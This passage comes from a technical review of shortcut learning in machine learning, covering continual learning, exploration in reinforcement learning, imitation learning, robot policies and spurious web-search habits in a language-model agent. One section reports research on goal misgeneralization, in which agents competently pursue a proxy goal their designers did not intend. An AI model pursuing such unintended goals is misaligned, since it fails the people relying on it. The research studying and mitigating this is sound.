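|---|---|---|---|---|
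| Plain fine-tuning | 50.4 | 39.5 | 86.9 | 8.1 |
| EWC | 52.0 | 42.5 | 90.7 | 8.0 |
| ER-ACE | 62.8 | 67.5 | 90.3 | 37.7 |
| New method based on V-REx | 63.4 | 70.2 | 91.5 | 40.8 |
| New method based on CORAL | 64.7 | 72.8 | 91.7 | 45.2 |

Most of the improvement over plain fine-tuning comes from replay, which ER-ACE already uses. The best new method beats ER-ACE by 1.9 points, or by only 0.7 points without the forest data. On the other five datasets, a network trained on all domains together averaged 73.6%, compared with 68.6% for the CORAL version, so learning in sequence still hurt performance considerably.

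The lead also depended on which domain was held out for testing. When Janetzky and colleagues chose different test domains for three of the datasets, the best new method averaged 59.8% and the best existing one 59.3%. The CORAL version, which had previously ranked first, fell to 57.9%. On the forest data, plain fine-tuning now beat every other method, with 49.2%. But when the memory was a quarter of its usual size, the best new method led by 3.6 points on three datasets.

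Janetzky and colleagues attribute the better results on unseen domains to the network learning causal mechanisms instead of shortcuts, but they didn't measure reliance on any particular cue. A digit rotated by 75 degrees is mainly an unfamiliar input, so a network can fail on it without having used a shortcut, and can improve by learning features that cope better with rotation. The forest data come closest to showing a misleading cue. Plain fine-tuning scored 8.1% there, below the 17% expected from guessing among six equally common forest types, so an unidentified feature it had learned in the other areas probably misled it.

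Matching features across domains can also miss a reversed cue. Suppose one town has red cars and white bikes, another has white cars and red bikes, and both have as many cars as bikes. A network whose features represent only colour would have the same feature averages and covariances in both towns, so the CORAL penalty would be zero. Replaying images from the first town would still reveal the problem, because a rule based on colour can't classify correctly in both towns. Comparing losses would too, because such a rule would have a low loss in one town and a high loss in the other.

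Janetzky and colleagues describe their work as the first to develop such methods for continual learning, but it isn't the first attempt at the problem. *Continual Invariant Risk Minimization* had already adapted IRM to environments that arrive in sequence, and *Domain Generalizable Continual Learning* (2025) introduced a setting in which a continual learner must do well on unseen domains. Its method adapts pretrained models and treats information about an image's content separately from information about its domain.

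The new methods require known domain boundaries. If the domains are unlabelled, Janetzky and colleagues suggest dividing the stream at artificial boundaries. This could work if conditions change slowly and the boundaries fall close to the changes. But if each artificial domain contains the same mixture of conditions, there will be no differences between domains for the penalty to use.

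## Experiments on exploration: can an agent expose its own shortcuts?

Because a reinforcement learning agent influences its own data, it can miss out on reward by following a shortcut and see no sign of this in the data. Suppose an agent earns one point for every bike it reaches. At each step it meets one white and one red vehicle and can approach only one of them. In the district where it learned, 60% of the white vehicles were bikes and none of the red ones were, so it always heads for the white one. Then it moves to a district where 90% of the red vehicles are bikes. It still earns 0.6 points per step and has no evidence that it could earn 0.9.

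If the white vehicles in the new district were all cars, the agent's reward would drop to zero and it would soon try something else. Ordinary experience can therefore correct a shortcut that stops earning reward, but it doesn't easily correct one that still earns some. Occasional random actions help only slowly, because an agent that picks at random 1% of the time approaches a red vehicle about once every 200 steps.

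### Why acting can reveal causes

People who see a doctor are more likely to be ill than people who don't, but making someone see a doctor doesn't make them ill. Schulte and Poupart (2024), in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*, use this example to separate two quantities. One is the probability of an outcome given that someone took an action, and the other is its probability if someone intervenes to bring the action about, written do(A = a). For a reward R, a state S and an action A, the two are equal,

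P(R | S, do(A = a)) = P(R | S, A = a)

if S includes everything that directly influenced the choice of action. An agent that learns from its own actions satisfies this condition because it chooses them from its own observations, perhaps with some added randomness.

An observer may not know everything that influenced the actions it sees. Schulte and Poupart describe a coach who watches a player but doesn't know when the player is injured. Suppose the player is healthy half the time. When healthy, the player shoots at 80% of opportunities and scores on 40% of those shots. When injured, the player shoots at 20% of opportunities and scores on 10% of those shots. The coach sees 34% of shots go in, but if the coach then tells the player to shoot at every opportunity, only 25% will go in. The player, who knows about the injury, can learn both success rates correctly.

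The argument covers the effects of actions but not the features of the state. When our agent approaches a white bike and earns a point, it learns that approaching caused the reward, but not whether the bike's colour or shape mattered, because it chose neither. To find out, it would have to compare white bikes with white cars or red bikes.

An agent also gets no data from acting about states it never reaches or actions it never takes. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an online agent as intervening each time it deploys a policy, and notes that data from one policy can also be used to evaluate others. A standard way is to divide each observed reward by the probability that the old policy would choose that action. An agent that approaches red vehicles in 0.5% of steps has to count each such reward 200 times to evaluate a policy that always approaches them, so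 the estimate is very noisy. If it never approaches them, it has no rewards from which to make an estimate.

### Learning from someone else's actions

In *imitation learning*, the learner copies an expert's recorded actions, and the problem of the uninformed observer can become severe. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to drive from images showing both the road and the dashboard. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes. Because braking usually lasts for a while, the light predicts very well whether the driver will be braking in the next moment, so the network learns to brake when the light is on. When the network drives by itself, it doesn't brake while the light is off, and the light stays off until it brakes. A network trained on images of only the road drives well.

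They reproduced this by adding the previous action to the inputs in several simple control tasks and Atari games. Networks with and without this extra input had almost no error on held-out recordings from the expert. But when the networks acted on their own, those with the extra input needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as those without it, or never did. In Pong, the network with the extra input played worse even though it predicted the expert's actions more accurately.

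An earlier driving study in the video game GTA V, which de Haan and colleagues cite, found a similar result without a planted cue. A network that also received the car's past positions predicted the expert's actions better than one that didn't. But it drove about half as far and had almost twice as many collisions, though collision counts varied greatly.

To find the misleading inputs, de Haan and colleagues trained one network to act with any subset of its inputs hidden. They then proposed two ways to choose among the subsets:

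- Ask the expert what to do in states where the different versions of the policy disagree most.
- Let the versions act, and fit a linear model that predicts their reward from which inputs were visible.

Thirty inputs have about a billion subsets, but the linear model has only 30 weights to estimate because it assumes that the inputs' effects on the reward are roughly additive. The paper reports that this approach needs far fewer questions to the expert than DAgger, a standard method in which the expert labels the states that the imitator reaches.

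*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) objects that these tests used simplified environments with an explicitly added cue. Its method assumes the misleading cue is the previous action, so it doesn't need to interact with the environment. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, need neither an expert to question nor a reward, but they must be able to choose the system's starting state. They prove that, under certain assumptions, their method never hides an input that influences the expert, and they demonstrate it on two small control problems, balancing a pole and moving a jointed arm.

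### Exploring more than the task requires

An agent that only has to solve its training environment can stop exploring once it has found the best route. Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu (2023), in *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, show why this can be a mistake if the agent will be used elsewhere. In their example, the agent trains on a 5 by 5 grid, where it starts in one corner and gets a reward for reaching a neighbouring corner. In the test, it starts in a different corner.

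Both agents in the experiment used Q-learning, which estimates the value Q(s, a) of taking action a in state s, meaning the total reward that will follow. One agent usually took the action with the highest estimate and sometimes a random one. The other took the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c √(log t / N(s, a))

where t is the number of steps so far, N(s, a) is how often the agent has tried that action in that state, and c sets how strongly it prefers rarely tried actions. Both agents quickly learned the best route in training. After 1,000 episodes, the second agent reliably found the best route from the new start as well, while the first did much worse and varied greatly between runs.

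The agents stored a separate value for each square and action, so they couldn't use either good or spurious features to generalize from one square to another. The experiment shows only that an agent needs experience in the places where people will use it.

For larger problems, Jiang and colleagues built EDE, in which several output heads on one network each predict a range of possible returns. EDE explores where the heads' predictions differ, because this indicates uncertainty that more data should reduce. When all the heads predict the same wide range, the outcome is uncertain in a way that more data won't change. Exploring according to total uncertainty, which includes both kinds, gave significantly worse test results.

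On Procgen, a set of 16 video games that generate new levels automatically, EDE's median score on the test levels was almost three times that of QR-DQN, the method it builds on. On Crafter, a survival game, EDE scored 11.7%, compared with 4.3% for the same kind of agent with ordinary exploration. However, Crafter has practically unlimited training worlds and doesn't test transfer to new ones. Neither benchmark had a planted cue, so the gains could come from better learning in general. EDE also needs more computation.

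### A background colour that predicts the right move

In *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*, Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2024) built an example with a known spurious cue. The agent has to reach the centre of a cross-shaped maze. Each of the four training versions has its own background colour and starts the agent at the end of a different arm. The test uses a white background, which the agent has never seen.

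An agent that always takes the shortest route from the top arm moves only down, and always on the same background colour. Each of the other arms is likewise paired with one move and one colour. The background and the agent's position therefore each predict the correct move perfectly.

Each arm has two squares, so there are eight squares outside the centre and 32 combinations of square and colour. The shortest routes include only eight of these combinations, but the agent can also move between the ends of the arms, so it can reach all 32. Across all 32, every colour occurs twice with each of the four correct moves, so colour no longer predicts the correct move.

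Weltevrede and colleagues compared two agents in 100 runs. One used PPO, a standard algorithm that trains mainly on states its current policy visits. It learned all four versions but often failed on the white background. The other also used PPO but began each episode with random moves, and it did much better on white. The additional states act like *data augmentation*, in which developers train a network on altered copies of its data, except that here the agent produces the variations by moving around.

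White is a new colour, so the test did not include a reversal. In this maze, swapping the four training colours between the arms would be a weak test of the exploring agent, because it had already practised those combinations. The agent's success on white is better evidence that it learned to ignore the background.

The agent could break the correlation because it could change its position while the background stayed the same. If walls had confined it to the arm where it started, exploration could not have broken the correlation, as with the two car parks that produced identical streams.

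### How exploration can create new correlations

Visiting more states doesn't help much if the agent learns the wrong values for them. Q-learning doesn't wait until the end of an episode to see how much reward an action brought. It trains the estimate Q(s, a) towards the target

r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The number γ, slightly below 1, gives later rewards less weight. The target depends on the agent's own estimate for the next state.

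The agent keeps testing these estimates along a route it takes often. But a random move may take it to a state where it has never tried the action it considers best. The target then depends on an untested estimate, and errors can spread from one state to the next.

Such errors can make the decision depend on colour again. Suppose the targets wrongly favour moving up from the right arm on a green background, but are correct on the other three colours. A network can match all these targets only with a rule that combines position and colour, so the extra states introduce a new spurious correlation even though they removed the original one.

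Weltevrede and colleagues looked for this effect in Four Rooms, a grid world in which the positions of the doorways and the goal vary. They added random moves to the replay memory of DQN, a neural-network version of Q-learning. Performance hardly changed in training and improved slightly in new layouts, but the average error of the estimated values increased.

### Explore-Go

Their method, Explore-Go, tries to get the additional states without the wrong targets. Each training episode has two phases:

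- The agent ignores the reward and explores for a random number of steps between 0 and K.
- The agent then treats the state it has reached as the start of a normal episode, tries to earn reward from there, and trains only on this part.

Because the agent repeatedly tries to solve the task from the unusual states, it also learns what its preferred actions lead to there. Discarding the data from the exploration phase matters, because when Weltevrede and colleagues added it to the memory in Four Rooms, value errors rose and performance in new layouts fell.

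Weltevrede and colleagues also compared Explore-Go with the part of EDE that keeps exploring at different rates throughout training. The EDE component covered more of the possible states and actions in Four Rooms, but had larger value errors and did worse in new layouts. This supports the explanation based on wrong targets, although they point out that their experiments don't fully isolate this cause.

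The results on other tasks were mixed. An earlier paper, *Explore-Go* (Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues, 2024), had already tested the method on Procgen. The table compares agents with and without Explore-Go for the same total number of steps, including exploration.

| Task | What is new in the test | Effect of Explore-Go |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-shaped maze | Background colour | Clearly better |
| Four Rooms | Doorways and goal | Better with both DQN and PPO |
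| 3D maze (ViZDoom) | 14 possible goal positions instead of 4 | Clearly better |
| Two robot tasks, from images | Starting and target positions | Clearly better in one |
| Two robot tasks, from exact positions | Starting and target positions | Slightly better at most |
| Procgen | Levels | No clear difference in 11 games, possibly better in 3, possibly worse in 2 |

In the three Procgen games where performance may have improved, other objects move on their own, so an agent meets varied situations without travelling far. Weltevrede and colleagues suspect that exploration was too weak in the other games. They used a separate agent, trained to seek novelty, to explore for up to 200 steps per episode. If this agent stays near the start, the method adds little variety and loses training data.

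Only the cross-shaped maze had a known spurious cue. In the other tasks, agents may have improved because they learned to cope with more layouts, not because they stopped using a shortcut. Most of the tasks also involve reaching a particular place, so it is unclear how well the method works for other goals.

### Choosing useful examples from stored data

When exploration is too dangerous or expensive, a learner may have to use existing recordings. This is called *offline* reinforcement learning. The recordings may already include counterexamples that are too rare to have much effect. In *Can Active Sampling Reduce Causal Confusion in Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Gupta, Rudner and colleagues (2023) tested whether showing the learner these counterexamples more often helps.

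One version trained several Q-networks together and prioritized examples for which the networks disagreed about how much better an action was than the alternatives. Another prioritized examples with a large difference between the estimated value and its target. Neither version requires knowing what the spurious cue is.

In the first test, an agent drives towards a traffic light behind other vehicles. A tile in the corner of the image turns yellow when the vehicle ahead is stopped, like a brake light. Stopping only when the tile is yellow is the right decision for 98% of the recorded data, but it fails when the agent is first in line at a red light. Under random sampling, the agent needed four times as many updates to reach a good policy with the tile as without it. Sampling informative examples more often removed most of this delay.

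The second test used a maze from Procgen. The goal was in the top right corner in 6,000 recorded episodes and in a random place in 200. Agents trained with random sampling became good at reaching the corner, even in difficult mazes, but were slow to learn to find the goal elsewhere. Agents trained with active sampling reached the same performance in half as many updates, though the final results differed little. The spurious cue delayed learning but didn't prevent it, as in the theory for simple cues.

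In the third, the racing game Enduro, the image also showed the previous action. Here active sampling also improved the final result, raising the reward from 660 with random sampling to between 890 and 1,000. All the active versions still did better than random sampling with only 70% of the data. However, Gupta and colleagues had tried the same cue in 20 Atari games, and it caused this kind of confusion in only a few.

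Active sampling can't supply counterexamples that are missing from the recorded data. It can also waste effort on noise, because an unpredictable reward keeps causing large errors no matter how often the learner trains on it. Versions based on disagreement should be less prone to this, but the tests didn't include this kind of noise.

### Making up the missing combinations

Another approach is to construct the missing examples. *Seeing is not Believing* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2023) considers correlations that come from a hidden common cause. For example, a self-driving car usually meets heavy traffic by day and light traffic at night. Human activity links brightness to traffic, but brightness doesn't cause traffic. An agent may learn to treat darkness as a sign of an empty road and fail when a special event fills the streets at night.

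Their method, RSC-SAC, changes one feature of a recorded state at a time. It finds another state that differs greatly in this feature but is otherwise similar, and copies that state's value for the feature. This could turn a busy street by day into a busy street at night. A learned model then predicts the next state and the reward, and the agent trains on a mixture of real and altered data. When training the model, the method penalizes unnecessary links between features, so that the model doesn't use brightness to predict something that depends only on traffic.

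Ding and colleagues built four driving tasks and four robot-arm tasks, each with a correlation that changed at test time. The table shows the average reward over the eight tasks, scaled so that ordinary training (SAC) scores 1 under the original conditions.

| Method | Original conditions | Changed correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Training with random noise on the states | 0.92 | 0.31 |
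| Training against an adversary that alters the states | 0.94 | 0.39 |
| Active sampling | 0.99 | 0.38 |
| RSC-SAC | 0.98 | 0.91 |

Making an agent robust to random noise did not help when a correlation changed. Noise alters every feature a little, while a busy street at night differs greatly from the familiar streets in one feature. Active sampling, adapted from the approach Gupta and colleagues tested, also failed on average, probably partly because training provided too few counterexamples for it to select.

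RSC-SAC depends on its model being right about states that may never have occurred. If traffic and brightness always changed together in the data, a model that predicts accidents from brightness alone would be as simple as one that uses traffic and fit equally well. With the brightness model, the agent would learn the shortcut from the altered examples. In one driving task, removing the learned links between features reduced the reward under the changed correlation from 1.02 with the complete method to 0.51.

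Copying a feature can also break a real causal link and create impossible states. Altering more than 80% of the training data lowered performance under both the original and the changed conditions. Ding and colleagues tested only states described by a short list of numbers. With images, the method would first have to identify which pixels represent traffic and which represent brightness.

### Goals that differ only in rare cases

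An agent can also learn the wrong goal. In *goal misgeneralization*, an agent acts competently in a new situation but pursues a goal its designers did not intend. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a mouse that learns to find cheese in a maze. If the cheese is almost always in the top left corner, the mouse may learn to go to the corner. Reaching the corner is a *proxy goal*, which leads to the same behaviour as the true goal in most training levels.

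A level is *distinguishing* if an agent can pursue the proxy goal perfectly and still do badly on the true one. Suppose the cheese is in the corner in 999 of every 1,000 levels, and finding it is worth 1 point. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.001 points on average compared with a perfect mouse. Ordinary training maximizes average reward, so it gives the mouse little incentive to correct this mistake. But in the rare levels where the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse may lose the whole point.

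*Regret* measures this loss. In level θ, the regret of policy π is

G(π; θ) = max_π′ V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

where V is the expected reward. (Unlike regret in online learning theory, this compares a policy with the best policy for a single level.) Minimax training looks for the policy with the lowest regret in its worst level. An adversary picks the levels where the agent has the highest regret, and the agent trains on those. For the corner-seeking mouse, these are the levels with cheese elsewhere.

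Maximizing the lowest reward wouldn't work as well. Every policy gets zero reward in an unsolvable maze, so an adversary that looks for low rewards could keep choosing such mazes. An adversary that maximizes regret would gain nothing from them, because the regret is zero when no policy could have done better.

### What the theorems guarantee

Training rarely finds a perfect policy, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume only that it comes within ε of the best possible result. Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training and β their share after deployment. A policy that pursues the proxy goal perfectly can lose more than C in each distinguishing level.

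Their first theorem covers ordinary training, with rewards scaled between 0 and 1. If α ≤ ε, some policy is within ε of the best average reward in training but, after deployment, pursues the proxy goal perfectly and loses more than βC. With α = ε = 0.001, β = 1 and C = 0.9, a loss of at most 0.001 in training can become a loss of more than 0.9 after deployment. The theorem shows only that such a policy is an acceptable result of training. Whether training finds it depends on things like which feature the network learns fastest.

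The second theorem covers minimax training. If the agent can see which level it is in, some policy has zero regret in every level. A policy within ε of the lowest worst-case regret therefore has regret of at most ε in every level. Its average regret is also at most ε for any mixture of these levels, however different from the training mixture.

The full guarantee requires an adversary that can choose any relevant level. If the adversary is slightly more limited, the guarantee is only slightly weaker, but an adversary with no access to levels that distinguish the shortcut from the intended behavior can't expose the shortcut.

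### Tests with mice, cheese and keys

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested agents in three grid worlds. In one, the cheese was usually in the corner, and in another it was usually on a dish. In the third, a mouse collected keys to open chests. Training levels usually had 3 keys and 10 chests, so every key was useful. Test levels had 10 keys and 3 chests, and a mouse that had learned to value keys for their own sake wasted time collecting keys it didn't need.

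With ordinary training on randomly generated levels, agents tended to pursue the proxy goal unless distinguishing levels made up about 10% of training levels in the corner and key worlds, or about 1% in the dish world.

They compared this with two methods based on regret. The first, PLR⊥, generates random levels, estimates the agent's regret in each and keeps those with the highest estimates for training. Even if only one level in 1,000 is distinguishing, 100,000 generated levels contain about 100 such levels, and a corner-seeking mouse should have far higher regret there than elsewhere. The second, ACCEL, also makes small changes to the levels it keeps. In the corner world, all the regret-based agents learned the right goal when only 1% of levels were distinguishing.

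ACCEL did best when it could calculate the true regret. It then worked well in all three worlds at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels tested, down to one in 100,000. With no distinguishing levels, it succeeded only if its changes to levels could create some, for example by moving the cheese out of the corner.

Outside such small worlds, a program usually can't calculate the best possible reward. The practical version instead estimates regret as the best reward the agent has ever earned in a level minus its recent average there. If the shortcut has always kept the mouse from reaching the cheese in a level, both numbers are zero and so is the estimate, even though the true regret is close to 1. The adversary then can't tell from the estimate that the agent is failing in that level.

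This problem was worst in the world with keys and chests, where an agent was unlikely to do well in a distinguishing level by chance. ACCEL with estimated regret did worse there than ordinary training. Its greater freedom to choose levels probably contributed, because it let ACCEL follow the misleading estimates more closely.

### What exploration costs

The four approaches find counterexamples in different places and fail for different reasons.

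| Approach | Source of counterexamples | Main way to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Exploring during training | The agent's own actions | The agent doesn't reach them, or the attempt does harm |
| Active sampling | Existing recordings | Nobody recorded any |
| Altered states | A learned model | The model relies on the same cue |
| Minimax regret | A level generator | It can't generate them, or the regret estimates are wrong |

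Exploration is the only one of the four that can discover something about the real world that is missing from both the data and the simulator, but it can also cause real damage. Suppose a robot needs 100 counterexamples to unlearn a shortcut, finds one in every 100 attempts, and has a 0.1% chance of a serious accident in each attempt. It will have about ten serious accidents before it unlearns the shortcut. Exploring in a simulator avoids these accidents, but only helps if the cue also fails in the simulation. Asking an expert avoids some of them, as in the imitation experiments, though de Haan and colleagues note that it may not be possible to put a human driver into the dangerous situations a learner gets into.

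Distance is another obstacle. An agent that moves randomly through a grid of streets is typically about 100 blocks from its start after 10,000 steps. If the colours reverse only in a district further away, it will probably need much longer to find out. Seeking novelty can speed this up, but new streets don't always contain counterexamples.

An agent that reaches a distinguishing level, where the shortcut and the intended goal lead to different behavior, still needs feedback. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is reliable in such levels, but point out that designers may have specified it badly for these unusual cases. If a careless designer had rewarded the mouse for reaching the corner, exploration would only have confirmed the wrong goal. In other cases there is no reward after deployment, and an agent could pass many red bikes without learning that they count.

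Most of these experiments also had a separate training period with many episodes, followed by a test without further learning. Explore-Go, for example, relies on a fresh start after each episode. An agent in a single continuing stream would have to alternate between exploring and doing its task, and it couldn't stop exploring permanently, because a cue might reverse later.

As long as no red vehicles are bikes, the agent from the beginning of this section loses about 3,000 points in a million steps, because its 1% of random choices makes it approach 5,000 red vehicles. When 90% of the red vehicles become bikes, a learner that moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards each new result needs about 11 red vehicles, or 2,200 steps, before it prefers them. After that it earns roughly 0.3 points more per step and recovers the 3,000 points within about 10,000 steps. If the district stays that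 way for only 2,000 steps, the agent will probably leave before it starts to prefer red vehicles.

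## Evidence from robots and language-model agents

A shortcut can affect the steps an agent takes even if its final answer is correct. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this with a language model that could search the web and run Python code. They trained it on 500 factual questions, where searching usually helps, and 500 mathematics questions, where code is more useful. In each run, they added a cue to all of the factual questions but none of the mathematics questions. They then added the same cue to new mathematics questions to see whether the model would search the web.

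### A tag that triggers a web search

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, with a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO. The model made eight attempts at each question and earned one point for each correct final answer. Training then made the attempts with above-average scores more likely. If attempts that included a search were right more often, the model learned to search more. But every factual question carried the cue, so the model could learn to search either when a question was factual or when the cue appeared.

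The table shows how often, in per cent, the trained models searched on mathematics questions. DeepMath questions are like those in training, and GSM8K is a separate set.

| Cue | DeepMath, with cue | DeepMath, without | GSM8K, with cue | GSM8K, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag that looks like a web-index label | 22.6 | 2.7 | 40.1 | 0.9 |
| Instruction to put the answer between tags | 23.4 | 1.7 | 9.5 | 0.0 |
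| Tag with the word "reference" | 9.5 | 1.8 | 21.3 | 1.2 |

The two versions of each question differed only in the cue, so these differences directly measure the model's reliance on it. Models trained on the same questions without any cue searched at most 3.9% of the time when a cue appeared in the test, so the model didn't start out with this tendency.

The extra searches often did little harm. The web-index tag raised the share of GSM8K questions on which the model searched by 39 percentage points, but lowered accuracy by only 1.4 points. A developer who checked only the final answers would probably miss the shortcut. With the instruction about answer tags, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 93.4% to 81.6%. That drop is larger than the increase in searches, so something else about the instruction probably contributed.

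### When the model learned the cue

Yang and colleagues also moved the instruction about answer tags onto some mathematics questions, so that training included counterexamples. When 80% of the questions with this cue were factual, it still raised searches on DeepMath by 11.7 points. At 70% it had no effect. They describe this as a threshold, but they trained only one model per setting, so its exact position is uncertain.

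In other runs, a cue associated with programming, such as the header of a Python notebook, appeared on all the mathematics questions. Despite this perfect correlation, these cues hardly increased the use of Python on factual questions. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to competence, because accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75% during training while accuracy on mathematics stayed between 45% and 50%. They conclude that a model may become more prone to such shortcuts as it gets better at using a tool.

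Their test results suggest a slightly different explanation. Before training, the model answered 58% of the DeepMath test questions correctly and only 25% of the factual ones. After training, it answered somewhat more than half of each correctly. The model was no worse at mathematics than at factual questions, but training improved its mathematics much less. The explanation may therefore be how strongly training rewards a change in tool use, rather than how good the model is at the task.

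The meaning of the cue mattered too. When the programming cues appeared on the factual questions instead, they perfectly predicted the need for a search, and the model learned to search. But they raised searches on mathematics questions by at most 3.5 points. A pretrained language model already associates some tags with searching, whereas the network in the coloured-digit experiments had no prior associations with red or green. Reinforcement learning seems to strengthen existing associations more easily than it creates new ones.

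It isn't known when during training the model began to rely on the cue. Yang and colleagues tracked accuracy over the 30 training steps, but they measured searches with and without the cue only at the end.

### A penalty for unnecessary searches

To remove the shortcut, they added a second language model, GPT-5 Nano, to judge whether a competent model would need the tool to answer the question. Each unnecessary call subtracts half a point, so a correct answer with one needless search scores 0.5 instead of 1. With this penalty, the model searched on at most 0.3% of the mathematics questions, with or without the cue, and its accuracy didn't drop.

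These results cover only mathematics questions. A model that had stopped searching altogether would have done just as well, so the test doesn't show that the model still searches when it needs to. The judge must also be free of the shortcut, because one that treated the web-index tag as a sign that a search was necessary would reinforce it.

This experiment is closer to the exploration studies than to learning from a stream. The agent chose its tools but didn't influence which questions carried the cue, so trying different tools couldn't separate the cue from the type of question. Training went through a fixed set of 1,000 questions about twice in 30 steps, and the cue's reliability never changed within a run. If training had continued on mathematics questions with the cue, the model might have unlearned the habit. However, the web-index tag reduced accuracy only slightly, which suggests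 that a reward for correct answers would correct the habit slowly.

### Robots that follow the camera angle

A generalist robot policy is a single network that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements for many tasks. Developers often train such policies on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million recorded episodes from many datasets. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) instructed three policies trained on this collection to put a spoon on a towel in a simulator. All three reached for a coke can instead, although the coke can task came from a different dataset than the spoon task. The failure looks like a shortcut, but the test doesn't show which part of the scene caused it.

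The structure of the collection makes shortcuts likely. Each dataset comes from a few scenes and camera positions, and the datasets have little in common. Of about 182,000 tasks, only 165 appear in more than one dataset. A policy may therefore recognize the dataset from the background and use that to guess the task.

Xing and colleagues describe this with information theory. Let u stand for what matters to the task, such as the position of the object, and v for what doesn't, such as the camera angle. They measure the link between the two as

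Ī(u, v) = 2 I(u, v) / (H(u) + H(v))

The entropy H measures how much a factor varies, and the mutual information I measures how much one factor reveals about the other. Suppose two equally large datasets have no positions or camera angles in common, and position and angle are independent within each dataset. Then

Ī = 4 / (C + 4)

where C is the sum of the four entropies within the datasets, in bits. If each dataset has one position and one angle, C is 0 and Ī is 1, because the angle gives away the position. With four equally common positions and four angles in each, C is 8 and Ī is 0.33. The angle still reveals which dataset an episode belongs to, but it no longer says which of the four positions is the right one, so the policy has to use something else as well.

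The link between position and angle also weakens when the datasets share positions and angles, but how much it weakens depends on how often each one appears. Suppose both datasets contain the same two positions and two angles, split 90 to 10 in one dataset and 10 to 90 in the other. The angle then still predicts the position correctly 82% of the time, even though the link would be zero according to the paper's bound for overlapping datasets.

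### Controlled tests with robot arms

For a controlled test, Xing and colleagues built pairs of datasets in LIBERO, a simulator with a robot arm. Each dataset in a pair had its own range of camera angles and its own object positions. The test combined object positions from one dataset with camera angles from the other. In the most extreme versions, policies followed the camera angle, went to the wrong place and never succeeded.

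Xing and colleagues then varied the datasets. Policies relied less on the camera angle when each dataset covered a wider range of angles or more object positions, and when the two datasets were more alike. This was true even of π0, a policy pretrained on large robot datasets, but a policy without language input didn't benefit from more object positions. Reliance on the shortcut usually declined before the success rate rose, so a policy may stop making one kind of error before it can do the task.

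More variety could also hurt performance. When Xing and colleagues increased the number of camera angles from 2 to 10 but gave each task its own angle, one policy's success rate fell to zero. The added angles made the camera's position a better clue to the task.

They repeated the basic experiment with a real arm and two cameras. At first, each camera filmed only one task. The table shows the fine-tuned π0's results on new pairings of camera and task. The middle column is a human rating of how much the policy followed the camera instead of the instruction, and both scores run from 0 to 1.

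| Training data | Reliance on the camera | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Two tasks, each from one camera | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| With a third task filmed from both cameras | 0 | 0.75 |
| With artificial images from the other camera | 0.15 | 0.55 |

Adding the third task worked best, although it didn't break the link between camera and task for the first two. If all four combinations of camera and task were equally common, Ī would fall from 1 to 0.4. A policy could still have learned to obey the instruction for the third task and follow the camera otherwise, without making any errors in training. Instead, the trained policy also followed the instructions for the other two tasks, perhaps because one rule was easier to learn than two.

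Artificial images from the other camera were less effective but required no new recordings. Xing and colleagues also swapped objects between existing images, which reduced reliance on the shortcut in a simulator and on a real robot arm. They didn't test either method on a collection as large as Open X-Embodiment.

All of this evidence comes from imitation learning on fixed recordings. No robot updated its policy during the tests or chose what to record. But the recordings show how a stream can create a shortcut. In one dataset from Berkeley, the background changed as people moved around the lab, and these changes coincided with changes in task. Xing and colleagues found this correlation in the data but didn't test whether a policy relied on it. A robot that learned continually in the same lab would meet one combination of background and task at a time.

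### Agents that learn by writing notes

Some language-model agents learn from experience without changing their weights. After each task, the agent stores a record of what happened or a lesson drawn from it, and it starts later tasks with some or all of this text in its context. This stage uses no gradients, so gradient starvation doesn't occur. Learning can also be much faster. An agent that has written "red vehicles are cars" can correct the note after seeing one red bike, whereas a network may need hundreds of updates. But the agent may also dismiss the red bike as a mistake and keep the note, or apply the note where it was never true.

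The second problem resembles bias transfer. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) reports that an instruction learned from one family of programming tasks can hurt performance on other families. Its method stores lessons by task family and retrieves them only for tasks in that family. In 27 comparisons with tasks in random order, this improved average performance on a 0-to-1 scale by 0.063 over a shared memory and by 0.055 over adding no new memories, so the shared memory was slightly worse than adding none. The method requires knowing which family a task belongs to, much as IRM requires knowing the environment.

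A lesson can hurt performance on other tasks because it is irrelevant, too specific or wrong, so none of these results shows that a lesson was a shortcut in the sense used for coloured digits or camera angles.

### What the benchmarks for such agents measure

A high score on a later task may come from a better model and not from experience. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, therefore run each agent twice on the same tasks, once with its accumulated experience and once starting afresh every time. Their normalized gain is

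g = (r_with − r_without) / (r_max − r_without)

where r is the average reward and r_max the highest possible average. An agent that scores 0.40 without experience and 0.55 with it, out of 1, has a gain of 25%.

The benchmark has six kinds of task, from repairing software to forecasting sales. In most, conditions change partway through. In the database task, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database, and the designers alter the database after question 20. For example, the old price column stays in place, but a new column holds the updated prices. An agent that relies on an earlier note about where to find prices will still get an answer, but it may be wrong.

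Asawa and colleagues shuffle the order of the tasks within each period, where the sequence allows it, and average the results of five runs. This reduces the influence of lucky or unlucky orders. They keep the periods in the same order, so the experiments can't show whether an agent would have learned different lessons if it had met the later conditions first.

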